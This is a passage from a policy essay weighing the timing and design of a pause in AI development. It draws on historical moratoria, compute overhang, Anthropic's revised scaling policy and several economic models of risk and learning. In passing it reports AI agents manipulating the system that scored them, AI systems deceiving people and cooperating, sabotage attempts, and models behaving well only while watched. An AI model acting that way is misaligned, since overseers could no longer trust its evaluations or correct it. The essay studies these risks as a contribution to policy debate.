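In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the blogger wolajacy (2026) gives an economic reason why a pause might not end. AI progress depends on cheaper computing, which arrives slowly, and on growing investment, which depends on market sentiment. Investors now put in money because they see progress, and that money pays for more progress. A pause would break this cycle, and wolajacy expects an "AI winter" to follow, like those of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding for AI research collapsed. wolajacy also argues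 that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and that people may never get a better chance than now.

But computing would keep getting cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years, which a much poorer industry could afford. The price might fall more slowly if AI companies stopped paying for better chips. Still, both earlier AI winters ended, and the researchers who restarted the field had far less to show investors than today's companies do.

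A crash also leaves usable equipment behind. Many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s went bankrupt after 2001, and others bought the cable cheaply and used it for the next two decades. AI chips go out of date much faster than cable, so a long pause would waste more of them. The essay gives good reason to expect that a two-year pause might take five years to recover from, but not that AI development would never resume.

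Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a pause is unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses help in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think, and that the worry makes sense only if people today are much more capable of acting than their successors will be. This is a strong answer to the fear that humanity would lose interest, but a weaker one to Barnett, who fears that many people would want to restart and the rules would prevent them.

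### Three earlier pauses

In *This time is always different*, the economist Robin Hanson argues from history that regions that blocked big changes have, on average, done badly as a result. He also writes that nobody has ever seen a committee use its power to hold back a big change until it looked good, and then allow it. He says such committees have usually blocked the change indefinitely, until outside forces overcame them. When a reader asked for an example, Hanson gave nuclear energy. Another reader pointed out that the United States has 94 working reactors, and Hanson replied that nuclear energy's potential was vastly larger.

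A further objection is that these are regional cases. A region that refused a technology could see its neighbours prosper with it. Some of the region's losses, such as business that moved abroad, would not occur under a global pause, because nobody would go ahead. The record also contains no technology that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to record it. Hanson's cases are therefore weak evidence of how much would be lost under a global pause. The objection does support his point about permanence, because if outside pressure is what usually ends a ban, a global ban might last longer.

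Three pauses in biology are closer to what people propose for AI.

| Pause | What stopped | Terms for lifting it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | Some experiments that combine genes from different organisms; worldwide but voluntary | An international meeting to assess the risks | Most work resumed under safety rules, which later became looser |
| New genetically modified crops in the European Union, about 1998 to 2004 | Approvals of new crops | EU rules on labelling and tracing | Approvals for import resumed, but farmers planted almost no new crops |
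| US funding for certain virus research, October 2014 to December 2017 | New federal money for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A federal policy for reviewing such work | Case-by-case review, then another pause in 2025 |

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off experiments such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. In 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by engineered bacteria. The Asilomar meeting comes close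 to the committee that Hanson says nobody has seen, although most of its members wanted to do the research themselves.

The European moratorium began without a founding document when the EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block further approvals until there were rules for labelling and tracing. The EU wrote the rules, and in May 2004 it approved a modified sweetcorn for import. But the public still disliked the crops, because its objections had never depended on those rules. In 2015 the EU let each country ban cultivation, and more than half did. European farmers have since grown almost no genetically modified crops except one maize that the EU approved in 1998.

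The American funding pause followed a series of accidents at government laboratories. It stopped 21 projects, and officials later exempted ten of them. They lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing each proposal, but scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause. So a government can lift a pause and later begin another. This history also suggests that adopting a new procedure may not prevent another pause if the disagreement continues.

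The first and third pauses covered a narrow set of experiments, and someone was assigned to write the rules for resuming. The scientists who wanted to resume also had a lot of influence. In Europe, the governments blocking approvals had to agree to restart them, and their voters gave up little by refusing, since shoppers could buy ordinary maize at about the same price.

Barnett lists the 1958 halt to nuclear tests among pauses that became bans, because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. But the halt had broken down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, so the treaty was a new agreement.

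As with recombinant DNA in 1974, some of the people building AI today are asking for restraint. But Berg was writing to a small community that depended mostly on public grants, while AI companies have investors to repay. Those companies would push hard to resume, which makes a permanent pause less likely and an unsafe resumption more likely. The American funding pause is a poor model for stopping AI, because the government does not pay for most of it. Reviewing each proposal separately, however, is much like Carlsmith's approval of one step at a time.

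The European case should worry supporters of a temporary pause most. The Future of Life Institute's statement requires strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence, so voters could keep a prohibition in place even after scientists were satisfied that it was safe to build. People would probably miss cures and higher incomes more than they missed modified maize, but only if they believed AI would bring these benefits.

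### What builds up while development stops

Overhang is another reason to hesitate about ending a pause. If a pause stops only large training runs, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, a company can use the accumulated chips and methods all at once.

Suppose the number of chips available for training doubles every year, and methods keep improving at the rate Carlsmith cited, which halves the computing power needed every eight months. The table shows how much a developer's effective computing power would have grown by the end of a two-year pause, depending on what the pause covered.

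| What the pause stops | Number of chips | Effect of better methods | Combined increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 4 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Training runs and the making of new chips | No change | 8 times | 8 times |
| The same, with methods improving half as fast | No change | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Training runs, new chips and research on methods | No change | No change | None |

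The increase grows quickly with time. A six-year pause that stopped only large training runs would end with a more than 30,000-fold increase.

Overhang does not usually make dangerous AI arrive sooner, because without a pause developers would have reached the same point at least as early. The danger is that after a pause they would get there in one leap, without having studied any intermediate systems. Barnett adds that people would see the leap coming and might keep extending the pause to avoid it, which would make the leap larger.

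A regulator could let developers use the overhang gradually, for instance by allowing the largest permitted training run to double every three months. Developers would then take fifteen months to use up a 32-fold increase, and nearly four years to use up the overhang from the six-year pause. This works only if the regulator keeps its authority after the pause ends, when companies will be most impatient.

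The other solution is to stop the overhang from building up. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that a long global pause that also stopped the production of some kinds of hardware could reduce risk significantly. It expresses much less confidence in a pause on large training runs in the West that did not restrict hardware. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also limit the overhang by restricting research on methods.

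Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, describes a design that he and 26 other researchers call a "hardwired" pause. Factories would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. People could use more AI during the pause without anyone collecting the means to train a better system, even by stealing or smuggling the new chips. Krueger's team estimates that governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of the training chips that already exist.

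Such a pause would leave little overhang, but it would take longer to end. The old training chips would wear out, and a government that decided to resume would have to wait for factories to switch back and produce enough new ones. That delay would give people time to prepare and make cheating harder. It would also bring about some of what wolajacy fears. Krueger wants an indefinite moratorium, so he may not mind, but someone who supports a pause because it is easy to lift should prefer a design that keeps some training chips in guarded storage.

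### Why it may be harder to stop later

Some people accept that the world will need a pause but want it to begin when AI reaches roughly human level, because they think AI is not catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level systems could help with safety research. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a version of this for a world that fails to agree on a global pause. The leading companies would stop together just short of superintelligence and spend their lead, perhaps two to six months, on alignment with the help of very advanced AI. Alexander calls this dangerous and much prefers a global pause, but thinks people should be ready to use it as a fallback.

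Others reply that stopping then would be harder than stopping today. An AI system that can replace an employee is worth much more than one that helps an employee, so companies would give up more by stopping and would lobby harder against it. If such systems can speed up safety research, they can also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress there is easier to measure. One person with a capable model might then do research that now takes a large team, and inspectors would struggle to find that person. Better methods would also let more people afford the necessary computing power.

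Managers who stopped would certainly lose money and might see a competitor go ahead anyway, whereas if they continued, disaster would be only a possibility. People in that position tend to find reasons to believe the risk is small.

The main counterargument is that political will grows as people see what AI does, especially if it takes their jobs. The events of 2026 give this some support. Early in the year Karnofsky, by then working on Anthropic's safety policy, wrote in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of his hopes. By November, Krueger was reporting that voters had sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres, and that the governor of Texas had lost to a candidate who promised to halt data-centre construction. He also cites polls in which Americans of both parties favour a pause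 on AI development itself. About 70 per cent of Democrats wanted American companies to pause alone until Congress acts.

Krueger founded a non-profit that warns the public about AI, and he interprets the results in favour of his cause. Many people who vote against a data centre are thinking of their electricity bills. But the polls on AI itself are harder to explain by electricity bills, and opinion changed a lot in nine months.

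A later pause would be easier only if the will to stop grows faster than the difficulty of stopping. Public opinion can change within months, but laws and treaties take longer. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects AI to become able to replace a company's best researchers that same year. If that forecast is right and legislators wait for more evidence, stopping may no longer be easy by the time they act.

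An early pause might also make a later one easier. One of Karnofsky's critics wrote that a short pause in the past few years would have achieved little by itself, but would have been worth supporting because it would have made future pauses much more likely. Governments would already have written the definitions and tested the inspections. But a first pause that went badly could make later ones harder, because opponents would be able to argue for years that it was expensive and achieved nothing.

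### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause later. In September 2023 it published the first responsible scaling policy, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company called its policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause on 24 February 2026.

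Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available. The company added that governments had moved slowly, and that it might be unable to build the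 strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable states was not yet possible.

Anthropic's promise is narrower under the new policy. It will delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

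Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded it had broken its word. One critic recalled that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses was bound to resist the Sirens. The same critic argued that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. Others said that people had chosen careers because of the promise, or pointed out that Anthropic's leaders would become very rich when the company went public.

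Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped that governments would turn such policies into regulation. The old policy also had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency. From the second version on, the clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

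Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, doubted that Anthropic would really pause even before it changed its policy. They disliked the change at first but came to think that honesty was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have meant very costly safeguards or a halt. Any promise to stop at a certain level of danger has this weakness if the company that makes it also measures the danger.

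The case fits the view that stopping gets harder, because Anthropic changed its policy as the more demanding thresholds came closer. If Karnofsky is right that the promise was never firm, the case is weaker evidence that stopping gets harder over time, but it still shows that a promise gives little assurance when the company that made it can rewrite it. In one version of the worked example, continuing was better than pausing only if developers had more than a 70 per cent chance of stopping in time. A company's promise alone cannot justify a figure that high, though a law that bound every company might. Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run shows that a company's willingness to slow down can also recover.

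Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research at once, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Alexander had suggested that it would be easier to get companies to promise a pause on condition that others joined. Irving doubts this, because the company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Anthropic had the same trouble with evidence about its own models. Under Irving's plan, the company would face this ambiguity only after it had stopped, when it had to decide whether the others were really following. Such a pause is unlikely to become permanent, since a company losing customers to its rivals would look for a reason to resume.

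## What is learned by waiting and by building

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. That year's AI systems could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's systems have all these abilities, so he thinks researchers can learn an enormous amount from them, which is why he now expects so much from an extra year or two.

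In the earlier worked example, waiting was better than building today only if it had more than about an 11 per cent chance of revealing a real danger. If Amodei is right, a slowdown today would exceed that threshold, though a pause in 2023 might not have.

### What the extra time would be for

Nora Belrose made a similar case in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that theoretical alignment research had achieved very little. One of her examples was Stuart Russell's work on "assistance games", in which an AI system helps a person whose goals it has to work out. She wrote that most people now considered it irrelevant to modern AI. She thought theoretical research might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas, and that a pause would deprive researchers of the experiments they needed.

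Researchers have more to study now. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated to manipulate the system scoring them, behavior that nobody could have examined in 2023.

If experiments on the AI of 2023 could teach people little about the AI of 2026, experiments on the AI of 2026 may teach them little about a superintelligence. Someone could reject every pause on the grounds that the next generation will be more informative, until a generation arrives that is too dangerous to study. Amodei's argument avoids this problem only if today's systems resemble the dangerous ones in the ways that matter. There is some reason to think they do, because they already deceive people and work together. However, Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about how a system will behave when it first has a real chance of taking over, and no system has had that chance yet.

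Some uses of extra time never depended on capable AI. Barnes needed only human debaters to find a serious flaw in debate as a method of supervision. Governments need years to negotiate treaties and train inspectors, and they could have started in 2023. Amodei says that pacing would give the public more time to deliberate about how people should use AI. His argument against an earlier pause is convincing for experiments on AI systems, but much less so for theory, laws and treaties.

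People also disagree about how much an extra year or two would help. Mowshowitz describes Amodei's view as an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If so, a year of careful testing and repair could help a great deal. Lifland, by contrast, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI, and he calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

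### When time alone reveals the harm

Economists have studied how quickly people should adopt a risky technology while they are still learning about it. Their answers depend on where the learning comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, each sector already using it may be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

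Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will happen, and let λ be the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing goes wrong, μ falls each year by about

λ × μ × (1 − μ).

In the main example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 it falls to about 3 per cent.

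A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. The least harmful sectors go first, and the others usually follow at an increasing pace as disaster comes to seem less likely. Suppose the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, half of all sectors would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. By their formula, no sector should switch for about 18 years, and the last should switch after about 40.

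If the new technology improves by 1.8 points a year more than the old one, the first sectors should switch sooner, after about nine years, but the last should wait almost 60. Faster improvement can justify a longer wait because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Also, when benefits grow quickly, most of their value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

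Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that regulators let less harmful sectors decide for themselves whether to adopt the technology, and bar the most harmful ones from using it until it has a better safety record.

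The 40 years are not a forecast for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 per cent by doubling a typical expert estimate of existential risk, to allow for lesser harms. In their example society survives the disaster, with some sectors stuck with the technology, so the result applies better to harmful uses of AI than to a takeover. They also admit that early use might help people learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

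### When only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance that people find out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

Suppose, for illustration, that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also causes damage of 4 per period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. A planner who could learn nothing should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 25 per cent. But if people can learn from using AI and can also withdraw it, adopting it everywhere is worth

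1 − 4μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ)

because they will keep it in the second period only if it has proved harmless. This is positive whenever μ is below about 39 per cent. Someone who thinks AI is 35 per cent likely to be harmful should therefore adopt it everywhere, expecting a loss at first, in order to find out.

The answer changes if nobody can withdraw AI from the places that have adopted it. At 35 per cent, the planner should not adopt AI at all. At 28 per cent, the planner should start with about 42 per cent of the economy, although without learning it would be best not to start. At 20 per cent, the planner should start with about 69 per cent instead of adopting AI everywhere. The prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and a mild pessimist bolder. Epstein's work on saving and investment had already suggested that learning can lead people to do either more or less.

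Gans accepts that people can learn a lot before release in some fields. Regulators test drugs and set building codes in advance because a drug or a beam behaves much the same outside the laboratory. People learn less from tests when the harm appears only after wide use, as with Collingridge's cars. Gans's example is a new social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial.

These economists therefore disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. Gans is thinking mainly of lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. With harms like these, a company that can withdraw its product has good reason to release it and watch closely. But if a system could defeat its makers, the people who discovered the harm might no longer be able to respond.

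Gans adds that a harmful technology is easier to withdraw if there is something to replace it. He cites nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did, and the industry then stayed with that choice. He suggests that governments pay researchers to develop kinds of AI the market neglects, so that there are alternatives if the dominant kind proves harmful.

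### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, AI companies learn by waiting and by building at the same time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company learns from each increase in scale and from the passage of time. A regulator acts for the public but may know less than the company. The company gains more from success than the public does, or suffers less from failure, so it is more eager to scale up.

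The regulator could tax the company as it grows, or set a fixed maximum size. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives a better guarantee than an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would itself scale up the technology, given the evidence so far, and forbids the company to go further. Below the limit, the company may do as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator then uses any new evidence to set the next limit, which may rise quickly, slowly or not at all.

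This rule gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as any other rule's. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned in private or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. If the company has learned nothing in private, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would choose on its own, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

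The speed limit leaves the public at least as well off as the regulator's own path would. A company that always goes as fast as the limit allows follows that path. A company that goes more slowly must have a reason, such as a worrying private test or the hope of learning more before it commits itself. Because the company is keener than the public to go fast, anything that makes it hold back would give the public even more reason to want restraint.

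Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only time-consistent rule among those with the best guarantee. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. If a rule is not time-consistent, the company can expect the regulator to change its mind, and can act on that expectation. Anthropic's 2023 promise had a similar weakness, since Anthropic came to prefer a different rule as the thresholds got closer.

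Any rule with the same guarantee has to set the same limits and let the company reach them without a net penalty. It could include payments below the limit, such as a fee that shrinks as the company approaches it. But such a fee gives the company a reason to speed up, even when private evidence has made it want to stop. The regulator would then do better to remove that incentive, a problem that doesn't arise if the rule has no payments below the limit.

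The table compares the three approaches.

| Work | How people learn about harm | Whether people can undo adoption | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology | Some sectors get stuck | Adopt gradually, starting with the least harmful uses |
| Gans | Only through use | Both cases | Adopt faster if people can undo it; if not, start with part of the economy or stay out, unless harm is very unlikely |
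| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Both ways | No | Limit the scale, and adjust the limit as evidence arrives |

The theorem supports an adaptive limit but doesn't determine how strict it should be. A regulator who has little evidence and fears the worst might set the limit at zero. The theorem also assumes a single company whose scale the regulator can see and control. Still, it gives a reason to prefer some pacing proposals to others. A waiting period that an agency could lengthen after a bad test would be closer to an adaptive limit than a fixed wait of 14 days.

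### Two kinds of danger

Time can also make a technology safer, if researchers use it to find better methods. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds when this is possible. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) takes the danger as given and focuses on whether safety research can reduce it fast enough.

Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. State hazard is the danger of operating a system of a given capability, and it adds up every month. Gan compares the two to the dangers of mountain climbing, where a climber can fall on each stretch of the route and also suffers from the cold and thin air on each day near the top.

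Going slowly doesn't reduce step hazard, and it adds months of state hazard. During a pause, step hazard stops, but state hazard continues as long as the existing system is in use. Delay therefore makes people safer mainly through the safety research done in the meantime.

Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

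P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. The probability is slightly lower than H because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened. Unlike a probability, H can be greater than 1. For example, a 75 per cent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

### Learning first

Gan takes his scenario from judgements by the AI Futures Project. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, the scenario takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk that people irreversibly lose control.

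A regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, and to let no level of capability arrive more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about that long to catch up if the leader stopped.

Without any safety research, running the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory uses all its computing power for safety, so the research takes a little over 17 months. The laboratory has 18 months plus the 12 months of allowed delay, or 30 in all. That is enough time for the research, but the laboratory also has to build the system. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings would take about 34 months, and no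 plan could meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

Gan proposes that once AI can automate software engineering, the laboratory should stop improving it and spend a year using all its computing power for safety research. The laboratory then develops AI at the same pace as it would have at full speed, but a year later. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so the laboratory has four times as much by then. It needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to match the original pace, and it uses the rest for more safety research.

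This policy keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. He calls this the productivity bound, and it is the lowest value that the regulator has to allow for. At the bound, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed in the main scenario. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the risk is 2 per cent.

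Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. They get nothing for the first 30 months, but AI improves so much in the scenario that the first two years account for only about 7 per cent of the five-year total. If the full-speed path took 36 months instead of 18, customers would lose 43 per cent.

Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling. Yet a laboratory without customers for two and a half years would have no revenue to pay for that growth, and investors might leave, as wolajacy expects in any pause. If the laboratory ended the year with no more computing power than it started with, it would have to give half of it to development again. Safety research would then be slower, and the policy would need higher productivity to succeed.

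Gan also compares four ways of using the same year of delay. The table gives the risk of catastrophe under each, assuming the risk at full speed is 75 per cent.

| How the year of delay arises | Risk if safety research works as assumed | Risk if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | 16% | 80% |
| A pause in which research computing goes to safety | 20% | 70% |
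| A pause in which all computing power serves customers | 63% | 71% |
| Using only older AI systems for AI research | 68% | 92% |

Amodei's question about what to do with the extra time therefore matters a great deal. A pause lowers the risk by about 55 percentage points if research computing moves into safety, but by only about 12 if everything goes to customers.

If safety research achieves nothing, two of the policies make matters worse, because they slow development without making the systems safer, and people spend more months living with dangerous ones. Restricting research to older systems does the most harm, because it causes most of its delay near the end, when the system in use is most dangerous.

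The pauses reduce the risk slightly even without useful research, because computing power builds up while the laboratory waits, and the laboratory then passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. Other writers worry about this buildup, known as an overhang. Gan's result depends on the assumption that moving fast does not make each step more dangerous, which those writers would dispute.

### Early and late pauses

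Gan's formula for the value of a short pause makes it clear why timing matters. Let A be the cumulative hazard still to come, m the rate at which safety research reduces it each month, and w the monthly hazard of running the current system. A month of pause then reduces cumulative hazard by about

m × A − w.

At the start of the scenario, with the laboratory's usual effort on safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A one-month pause at that point would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 72 per cent.

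By about month 16, a month of research reduces the danger by only about 0.08, because the laboratory has already passed through some of the danger that the research could have reduced. The main change, however, is that the hazard of running the current system has risen from 0.002 to about 0.08 a month. Pausing for a month of research now adds as much danger as it removes, and pausing later adds more than it removes.

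Bostrom gave the opposite advice, to save the pause until the system exists. Two of his assumptions explain the difference. In the scenario described earlier, safety research becomes more than 20 times as productive once the system exists. His system is also harmless until launch, so waiting while it is in the laboratory adds no state hazard.

Gan tested how far he would have to change his own assumptions to favour a later start for a year-long pause. When he assumed that safety research became three times as productive during the scenario, it was still best to pause at the beginning. When he assumed that half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applied to the final system, the best start moved to about month 2, but the gain was negligible. With both assumptions, the best start was around month 9, and the pause left a risk of 27 per cent instead of 30.

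Bostrom's advice is right if later research is much more productive, early knowledge goes out of date, and a capable system is fairly safe to keep while people study it. Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a claim about the first two conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the third.

Pausing too late is the more serious mistake in Gan's scenario. It can make a catastrophe more likely, while pausing nine months too early loses about three percentage points at most in the cases he tested. A regulator who also had to keep to a monthly ceiling might have little room for error. With productivity tripling, half of early knowledge fading and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a year-long pause would have to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it began earlier, the research would not protect people from the final systems, and if it began later, the laboratory would already have broken the ceiling.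 Officials would have to recognise this window of about ten weeks while capability was rising faster than ever.

"Early" in this scenario means the point when AI can automate software engineering, so Gan's result does not settle whether to pause before then. Today's systems are probably safer to keep running, but the lessons researchers learn from them would have to hold through more generations of systems.

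### What nobody has measured

Gan stresses that the inputs are judgements, not estimates from data. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project, and he notes that others give much lower figures. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the risk that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25 per cent, and in surveys of AI researchers the typical answer is between 5 and 10 per cent.

The productivity of safety research is even less certain, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of it removes. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of independent risk assessments would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this as the effect of a year-long pause at the start and calculates from it that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The 2.9 months per halving, the 8 per cent risk and the value of an early month all depend on that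 figure.

The same figure affects how one judges Anthropic's 14-day wait. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, and a 14-day wait for each would add up to 12 weeks. At Gan's assumed rate, 12 extra weeks of safety research at the start would remove about a fifth of the later danger, or about 6 per cent if the research were a quarter as productive.

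It would help to measure how much safety research reduces dangerous behaviour and how much of that improvement carries over to stronger systems. The second measurement matters because the learn-first policy would fail if half of early knowledge no longer applied by the end, even if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes.

Researchers can count small AI failures, such as attempts to sabotage a task or deceive a supervisor, even though they cannot count AI takeovers. A company could take the safety methods it had on a certain date and test them on an older system and a newer one. Suppose the methods cut sabotage from eight attempts per thousand tests to two on the older system, but only from twelve to six on the newer one. They halved the sabotage rate twice on the older system and once on the newer one, so half of the protection carried over. Companies already have the methods of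 2024 and the systems of 2026, so they could start now.

Better evidence would also reduce the losses from caution. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory could learn for seven and a half months instead of a year, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of five years' services instead of 13. If the evidence instead indicated that productivity was less than half his figure, a year of delay would not be enough to keep both promises, and Lifland's call for many years of delay would look much stronger.

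These tests would probably make safety research look more productive than it is, because an AI system, like Bob the mock dictator, may behave well only while people are watching. A regulator should therefore assume that safety research is less productive than researchers' measurements suggest.

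## How rivals change the value of waiting

A developer who waits loses the option to build once somebody else builds. If a rival launches a superintelligence during the pause, everyone faces whatever risk the rival took, and what the developer has learned about its own system no longer matters.

### When someone else can use the option

In the worked example, building today was worth 40 and waiting for full information was worth 72. Let s be the probability that a rival builds during the wait. Suppose this rival is less careful, so its system has a 0.4 chance of being dangerous instead of 0.2, and suppose everyone shares the benefits if it turns out to be safe. To the developer who waited, the rival's launch is worth 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 180 = −18. Waiting is then worth

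(1 − s) × 72 + s × (−18) = 72 − 90s

which is less than 40 once s exceeds about 0.36.

If the rival is as careful as the developer, its launch is worth 36. Waiting is then worth 72 − 36s, and building today is better only if s is above 0.89. So the fear that a rival will build first is a weak reason to hurry if the rival would take the same care and share the benefits, but a stronger reason if it would keep them. The table shows the value of s above which building today is better.

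| Chance that the rival's system is dangerous | Everyone shares the benefits | The developer gets half as much | The developer gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

A less informative pause lowers all these limits. If waiting reveals only half of real dangers, for example, the 0.36 falls to 0.19.

These figures also assume that building first stops the rival. If the rival is just as likely to launch after the developer launches a safe system, and the rival's system is just as dangerous, then building today is worth only about 40 − 90s, which is about 32 less than waiting, whatever s is. A careless rival is therefore a reason to hurry only if the developer's system could prevent the rival's launch. A system with that much power over other countries would bring the concentration of power that worries Carlsmith.

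### A race that neither side wants

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of the system, π the probability that it is aligned, D the loss to each country if it is not, and I the cost of deploying it. The country that deploys first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the benefits. The leader's payoff is

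(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both payoffs contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, because a misaligned system would ruin both countries whoever launched it. The loss cancels out when a country compares leading with following. As long as S is below one half, leading is better whenever V is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But deploying is worth more than nothing to the leader only if V is above

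(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

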